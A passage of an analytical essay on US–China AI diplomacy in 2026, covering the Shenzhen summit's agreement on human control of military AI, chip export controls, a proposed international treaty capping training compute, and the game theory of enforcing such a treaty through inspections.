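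American officials don't want the dialogue to lead to anything much stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington had already decided to press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the current relationship could produce, partly because China is near enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

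### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than a hotline because testers might find a fault before it did harm. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

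Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), China's account says Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But that account doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

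Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. An officer with three seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision but can do little more than trust the machine. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding leaves both armies free to develop more autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months earlier.

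Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump told journalists he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump said they both wanted moderate safety regulations, but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate on military AI while trying to win the race, he answered that the two were unrelated. That may be true of a rule against fully autonomous attacks, but a limit on the most capable models would directly affect who was ahead.

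Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Britain would take over the group's presidency. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on common AI standards in a "pact" at their Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico article of 4 December, says he would probably avoid any major announcement in Miami and start with private talks. Britain has an obvious interest in a pact, since it is unlikely to beat the United States and China in an AI race but would also suffer in a catastrophe. The pact would still need the United States and China to agree.

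### Winning with chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to protect its lead. With fewer good chips, Chinese companies train models more slowly and can run fewer copies. Yet Trump has allowed sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists the restrictions on the H200 among the controls the United States has eased. The American government takes a share of the revenue from such sales, according to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*.

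Officials have also defended selling chips as a way to win. In July 2025, when the administration was reopening sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have fewer customers and less money to catch up. People who want to deny chips to China mostly care about who builds the most capable AI, while in this argument for selling, the contest is over whose technology the world uses. Someone who wants America to win could therefore support either policy.

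Neither argument explains everything the government has done. When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he stressed benefits to American workers and taxpayers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Keeping a trade truce is a third aim, and it can conflict with both ideas of winning.

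The plan to make China dependent doesn't seem to be working well. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China doesn't want the chips, selling them creates little dependence, and refusing to sell them wouldn't slow China much.

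On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give such companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take nearly eleven years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the point at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time, presumably because a company could otherwise rent many small ones.

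China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still met Trump three days later. The two countries can evidently hold talks about accidents despite new controls, but such controls may be harder to reconcile with an agreement that requires China to open its data centres.

### Chips for people who put extinction first

Someone who puts extinction risk first wants fewer dangerous training runs anywhere, so a chip buyer's nationality matters only if it changes the risk. As long as customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to somebody else. If an American company uses it to train a more capable model, the export ban may not have reduced the danger.

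People with this priority therefore disagree about export controls. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support them. Amodei does so because he wants American companies to have time to slow down, but that time helps only if the companies use it for safety.

The main counterargument is that export controls make an agreement harder. Chinese officials used the Geneva talks to complain about the controls, which also push China to make its own chips. If China built a large chip industry, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and could no longer rely on Nvidia's sales records. Someone who wants a treaty might prefer China to buy American chips, because the United States could stop supplying them if China broke its promises. But China could use chips it had already bought to break the agreement.

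The best policy for reducing extinction risk may be to keep the controls and offer to relax them in return for inspections. That would give China a reason to accept limits, if it believed the offer. But a politician who had defended the controls as a way of beating China would find it awkward to trade them away.

### Letters and treaties

The humanity framing has so far produced statements and plans, none of which binds a government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. This range of signatories suggests that the demand isn't tied to one party. The statement includes no way to make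 a rival country obey the ban.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, and Amodei gave his September essay a similar title. In November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang's essay is striking because he had earlier warned Congress that China was outspending America on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

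Detailed proposals also exist, including "AI 2040: Plan A" and an international convention that MacAskill has suggested. One of the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could carry out runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations under supervision. The limit is so low because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that takes 64 times the limit today would fit under it in four years.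 The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

To check compliance, countries would track new chips from the factory and move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into registered data centres. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so anyone cheating would have to hide many more chips. Inspectors would check how owners used the registered chips. Banned research is harder to find, since a few people can do some of it with pen and paper, so the plan also relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

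Other countries would put growing pressure on a country that broke the rules, and could eventually disable its data centres by force. The use of force is the most troubling part of the plan, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent. But a treaty without penalties would give a determined cheat little reason to stop.

The institute admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and that technical progress could make it less effective. The agreement would also end much of the growth investors expect from AI companies. Some of the mechanisms it would need are more plausible than the limits, since the American rule of 16 November already makes data centres investigate who owns their customers. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. But both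 governments would have to trust the monitoring AI, and doubts about whether AI can be trusted were the reason for the agreement.

### When could rivals agree?

Countries that want to win can still keep an agreement if cheating is likely to fail. In the first case of the two-country example, mutual restraint is worth 70, racing alone is worth 90 and racing each other is worth 48. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth

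90(1 − *d*) + 48*d*

which is less than 70 once *d* exceeds about 48%. Neither country has to stop wanting victory for this to work.

Inspections also reduce the need for trust. In the stag hunt, a country had to be at least 77% sure that its rival would hold back. If its own inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheating rival in time, it has to be only 63% sure, and if they have a 90% chance, about 25% sure.

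These figures apply only if cheating is discovered early enough to matter. If AI improved itself so quickly that a month of secret work gave a decisive advantage, discovering the cheating after six weeks would be too late. A treaty would be easier to enforce before anyone was close to building such AI.

Race framing can still make agreement impossible if it persuades leaders to value victory highly enough. If each country values its own victory at 100, racing is worth 48 to each, but if each values it at 160, racing is worth 72. Both would then prefer racing to a treaty worth 70, even a perfectly enforceable one. Fear of losing makes a well-inspected treaty more attractive, because lowering the value of a rival's victory from 20 to 0 lowers the value of racing from 48 to 40. A government that fears a Chinese superintelligence might therefore sign a treaty that one hoping for American dominance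 would reject.

### Fear or national interest?

The 2026 talks resumed soon after Mythos appeared, perhaps because it frightened both governments, though they may not have feared the same thing. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", which sounds more like fear of falling behind the Americans than fear of AI escaping everyone's control. American officials could see that a rival might soon have something similar.

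Relations were also improving for other reasons. DigiChina describes about six months of gradual de-escalation before the May summit. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls, and AI talks could help it do both. Trump wanted trade deals, especially for farmers. The two presidents might have agreed on some kind of AI dialogue even if Mythos had never existed.

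China's language about humanity also fits its interests. In July, Xi called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help poorer countries build their own AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Sharing open models wins China users abroad and weakens the American lead. Xi may mean what he says, but Baruch also spoke for humanity while presenting a plan that suited the United States.

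Both explanations are probably right. Fear of accidents and cyberattacks gave the governments something urgent to discuss, and national interest limited what they would accept. Their agreements cover dangers that could hurt either country, and they don't require the leader to give up its lead or the follower to stop catching up. Officials could want a phone line for emergencies, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital, without believing that AI might cause extinction.

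If concern for humanity decided policy, one government would probably have accepted a serious disadvantage to lower the risk to everyone. The United States might have offered to delay its next models if China stopped work on comparable ones, or China might have let inspectors into its largest data centres. Neither has made such an offer in public. American race framing is one obstacle, but the Chinese officials in Geneva also refused to treat loss of control as a practical problem, and a government won't give up much to avoid a danger it doesn't believe in.
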